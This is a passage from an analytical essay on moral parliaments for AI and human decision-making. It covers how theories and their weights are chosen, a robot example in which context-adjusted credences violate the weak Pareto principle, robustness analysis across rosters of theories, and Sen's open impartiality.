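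A complete record can also contain errors. Zohny reports on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog that the personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran four versions of an adviser 500 times each. Versions that divided the reasoning among several models scored higher for giving reasons and for agreement with ethical principles, but the system's own models did the scoring. Kim and Ahn say that the results do not establish that the advice was morally sound, which they call normative validity.

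### The search for neutral weights

The critic's argument would lose much of its force if there were a neutral way to choose the theories and their weights. Equal seats, the obvious candidate, favour no theory on the list, but someone still has to decide what counts as one theory. Consequentialism gets a third of the seats if the only other theories are deontology and virtue ethics, and a fifth if care ethics and contractualism join them. If the list of three is expanded to four by replacing consequentialism with two versions of utilitarianism, consequentialists get half.

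Experts are another possible source. The PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers which approach to ethics they accepted or leaned towards, letting them choose more than one. Virtue ethics came first with 37.0%, followed by deontology with 32.1% and consequentialism with 30.6%. Among those who chose only one approach, virtue ethics still led with 25.0%, but consequentialism (21.4%) overtook deontology (19.7%). Even a single survey therefore gives two rankings, depending on whether one counts the philosophers who chose more than one approach.

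The table compares several sources, leaving out "other" answers and scaling the rest up to 100%. The last column uses expected choiceworthiness to apply each set of weights to the scores Ouwerx and colleagues chose for whether a starving person may steal food. It assumes all consequentialists share the utilitarian scores.

| Source of weights | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | May she steal? |
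|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal seats | 33% | 33% | 33% | No |
| Equal seats, two versions of utilitarianism | 50% | 25% | 25% | Tie |
| Philosophers, all choices counted | 31% | 32% | 37% | No |
| Philosophers who chose only one approach | 32% | 30% | 38% | No |
| Effective altruists in 2019 | 87% | 4% | 9% | Yes |

If the list included three versions of utilitarianism, equal seats would also produce a yes, by 0.56 to 0.44. Both ways of counting philosophers give the same answer as three equal seats, so the choice between them matters little in this case. Counting effective altruists instead of philosophers reverses the answer.

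Philosophers' study of the arguments would be a good reason to give their views more weight if philosophical opinion tended towards the truth, but nobody knows whether it does. Also, only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the survey's target group completed it. Nor does a philosopher's preferred theory settle how she would vote. In the survey, 22% favoured pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people, although 31% favoured consequentialism. A parliament that gave 31% of its seats to delegates who always maximise the number of lives saved would therefore overstate support for pushing.

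Using the public's views would answer the complaint that a small profession should not decide for everybody, but those views are rarely organised into theories. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum and sorted the reasons people gave for their judgments into 60 values. Autonomy was the most common, with 5.5% of mentions, followed by compassion (4.5%) and respect (4.2%).

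To turn such figures into seats, someone would have to assign each value to a theory. Deontology would get 13.2% of the mentions if respect, honesty, integrity and justice all counted as deontological, but only 6.4% if honesty and integrity counted as virtues instead. Reddit users are also a poor sample of the public, so the weights would not be representative even if people agreed on how to sort the values.

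Asking language models for the weights would make the problem worse. When Russo and colleagues had models judge the same dilemmas, autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the values they mentioned, four times its share among people. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. The models also raised rarer concerns, such as inclusivity and child welfare, less often than people did.

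All these sources draw mainly on Western thought. The PhilPapers Survey included no questions from non-Western traditions because its organisers could find none that enough respondents would know and that suited a multiple-choice format. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models and found that almost all the theoretical frameworks came from Western philosophy and psychology. The rare exceptions included one paper that drew on Sanskrit moral tales and another on traditional Chinese culture and contemporary norms.

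A roster of utilitarians, Kantians, virtue ethicists, care ethicists and contractualists may look more diverse than it is. Someone who believes, as many Confucians do, that people's duties come largely from their roles in family and society would have no delegate of her own. Virtue or care ethicists might share some of her conclusions, but nobody can measure how often without seating her view and rerunning the vote.

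### When context changes the weights

Whoever takes weights from a survey must also apply them to situations the survey did not describe. *Accounting for Context* argues that the weights should then change. People often state their moral views about simplified cases, in which the consequences are certain. When consequences are hard to predict, a theory that judges acts by them deserves less weight. A theory that relies on fixed rules may deserve less weight in an unforeseen situation, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles.

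Adjusting credences in this way can violate the weak Pareto principle by overriding a ranking that all the theories share. In the paper's example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One contains insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The other contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism scores saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere, scores the two options at 4 and 3. Both theories rank saving the insulin higher.

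The robot begins with 60% credence in act utilitarianism and 40% in two-level utilitarianism. It has too little computing power to predict consequences reliably, so the paper multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its judgment rests on prediction, and then rescales. Both theories rely on prediction to judge the insulin, so the credences there remain 60% and 40%. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism relies on a rule to save lives, which needs no prediction. The credences there become about 13% and 87%. The expected scores are

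insulin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

patient: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61

and the robot saves the patient, against the preference of both theories.

The violation arises because the robot adjusts its credences separately for each option. If it had ignored context and used its original credences for both rooms, the patient would have scored only 1.2 and there would have been no violation. The paper proves that expected choiceworthiness can violate the principle under two ways of making such adjustments.

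*Accounting for Context* accepts the violation of the weak Pareto principle. It compares the case to admissions at UC Berkeley, where women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. On this view, the robot has a good reason to trust a simple rule over an unreliable prediction, and the principle is too strict.

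One reason to doubt this defence is that the reversal depends on where each theory's scale begins. Suppose someone adds 3 points to both of act utilitarianism's scores, making them 4 and 3. The theory still prefers the insulin by one point, but the insulin now scores 4 overall and the patient 3, whatever the credences, so the reversal disappears. A change that leaves every theory's preferences intact should not decide which room to save. A parliament can avoid the problem by adjusting its weights to the situation as a whole and then using the same weights for every option. Under expected choiceworthiness, a preference that all the theories share will then always prevail.

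### Rosters and prior probabilities

Conclusions in Bayesian statistics also depend on a starting point. A Bayesian begins with a prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before seeing new evidence, and revises it as results arrive. Two people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same experiment, and few scientists would call their calculations worthless for that reason. A defender of moral parliaments could say that a roster with weights is a prior over moral theories.

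An honest report of either a Bayesian analysis or a moral parliament's verdict states the starting point, and a hypothesis or theory that starts with zero probability can never gain any. But Bayesians can often expect disagreement over priors to fade as evidence accumulates. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis 20% and another gives it 80%, and three independent results are each ten times as likely if it is true than if it is false. The first person's probability then rises to 99.6% and the second's to 99.98%.

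We have little evidence of that kind about moral theories. People test them against intuitions about cases, such as the judgment that it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. But deontologists treat that intuition as evidence against utilitarianism, while many utilitarians dismiss it as a product of evolution or habit. Because the two sides disagree about how much such intuitions count, more intuitions need not bring them together. A parliament also turns credences into a decision without revising them.

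If a statistician has left out the true hypothesis, new data may fit all the others badly, and she can then tell that something is wrong. But a moral parliament reaches a verdict just as easily when a theory is missing, as Kira's does without Animal Welfare, and nothing in the result shows the omission.

### Claiming only what every roster supports

Statisticians who cannot agree on a prior can repeat the analysis with several and report which conclusions hold under all of them. This approach, called robustness analysis, would also suit moral parliaments. Whoever runs a parliament would list the rosters of theories that a reasonable person could defend, report the verdict of each, and claim only what all the rosters support.

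The result is often a partial verdict. When Kira leaves out one view at a time, the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness is sometimes the curry and sometimes the linguine, but never the pie. She can therefore reject the pie if she chooses by expected choiceworthiness, but she cannot claim that the curry is the right choice on every roster.

For the COVID budget, suppose the admissible rosters are the full parliament of six worldviews and the six parliaments that each omit one. Under expected choiceworthiness, vaccine research wins on six rosters and vaccine outreach on the other, so the claim that a vaccine project should come first holds on all seven. It also holds under the Borda rule, where outreach wins on every roster. Under expected choiceworthiness, the published weights and shares give only three of the ten pairs of projects the same order on all seven rosters. Research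 always beats air filters and antivirals, and outreach always beats antivirals.

The biologist Richard Levins recommended a similar method in 1966 for ecological models, all of which simplify nature in some way. If several models with different simplifications gave the same result, he thought, it probably did not depend on any one of them. He described the truth found in this way as "the intersection of independent lies". Independence is essential if agreement is to count as evidence. Suppose three parliaments choose between two options, either of which is equally likely to be right, and each parliament has a 70% chance of choosing correctly. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the probability that they are right rises to about 93%:

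0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If they always make the same errors, it stays at 70%.

Rosters that differ by one member are far from independent. Any two of the six reduced healthcare parliaments share four of their five worldviews, and all six use the same factual estimates. Personas can share even more. OpenAI's o3 cast all twelve ballots in Zohny's two ventilator debates, so the lack of votes for the essential-worker policy is weaker evidence of agreement against it than twelve independent ballots would be. Even agreement between panels built on different models may reflect a common leaning, because Keshmirian and colleagues found that discussion moved groups of identical models in the same direction for all six models they tested.

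Independence between rosters matters less if the claim is more modest. A health authority that says "no roster we consider reasonable would put antivirals first" is reporting how well its decision holds up given its own doubts. For that purpose, the rosters can overlap as much as its members' opinions do. It would need independent rosters only if it treated their agreement as evidence that the decision was morally correct.

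The harder objection is that someone must still decide which rosters are admissible, and that choice can determine which claims survive. In the COVID case, a roster that omits both Social Engineer and Libertarian ranks mask mandates first under expected choiceworthiness. If that roster is admissible, the claim that a vaccine project should come first does not survive. If parliaments with a single worldview are also admissible, no ranking of any two projects survives, because at least one worldview prefers the first and at least one prefers the second. Admitting only a narrow set of rosters gives a definite answer, but critics can call that answer rigged.

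This objection weakens robustness analysis but does not defeat it. People who disagree about a single roster may find it easier to agree on a range, since nobody has to accept a rival's weights as correct. They can also publish the range before calculating any verdicts, so that nobody can exclude a roster for giving an unwelcome answer. And they can report where each claim fails, so that a reader who would admit more rosters can see which conclusions to give up. Snoswell and colleagues make a related proposal for testing language models, arguing that researchers should put more emphasis on reasonableness and consistency because reasonable people can disagree about morality. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference answer and only 10 assessed whether the judgments were reasonable. Their proposal faces the same difficulty, since someone has to decide where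 reasonable disagreement ends.

### Perspectives from outside the parliament

Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009) offers an argument about who should be able to challenge that boundary. Sen contrasts closed impartiality, in which only the members of a group judge what is fair, with open impartiality, which also draws on outsiders' views. His main example of the closed kind is John Rawls's original position, in which the members of one society choose principles of justice without knowing their place in it. Adam Smith's impartial spectator is open, because the spectator may come from far away.

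Sen finds three problems with closed impartiality. The group may neglect outsiders whom its decisions affect. Its decisions may also change who belongs to it, as a population policy does, so there is no fixed group to consult. Finally, its members may all share a prejudice that none of them notices. Smith's example was infanticide, which even educated Athenians accepted because it was an established custom. A vote that treated every Athenian equally would not have exposed the mistake.

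A moral parliament can be closed in the same ways. It may treat all the seated theories fairly even though they all ignore the same concern. If every view on Kira's roster counted only human welfare, changing their weights would never give her a moral reason to avoid the pork or the clams. Robustness analysis would not help either, because every roster drawn from those views would agree. On Sen's argument, a verdict's stability across familiar theories is weak support for its objectivity until people who hold other theories have had a chance to object.

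People may deserve a hearing because a decision affects them or because they can point out something the members have missed. The second reason requires only that the members consider the argument, so Sen does not conclude that every outsider should have a vote. A parliament could consider outsiders' arguments by publishing its roster, inviting people from other traditions to propose theories, and rerunning the vote with each serious proposal included. This would take very little work for a calculated parliament. For a panel of language models, adherents of the new theory would also need to check that its persona represented them properly.

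A follower of Rawls could reply that the people who must live with a decision have a special claim to make it. An English hospital owes its patients a justification they can accept, but it may not owe one to every moral tradition in the world. Open impartiality also has no natural stopping point, because there is always another perspective to consult. Some perspectives, such as a doctrine of racial supremacy, should not influence the verdict at all. Sen can answer that outside views must survive public scrutiny, but someone then has to judge whether they do.

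The reply gives the hospital a good reason to limit who votes, but no reason to ignore a sound objection because an outsider made it. If a Buddhist critic objects that none of the seated theories considers how a policy affects the character of the staff who carry it out, the hospital can check whether that is true and whether adding the concern changes the verdict. It can do this without giving Buddhism a permanent seat or deciding how probable Buddhist ethics is. If the verdict changes, the hospital should say so when it publishes its recommendation.
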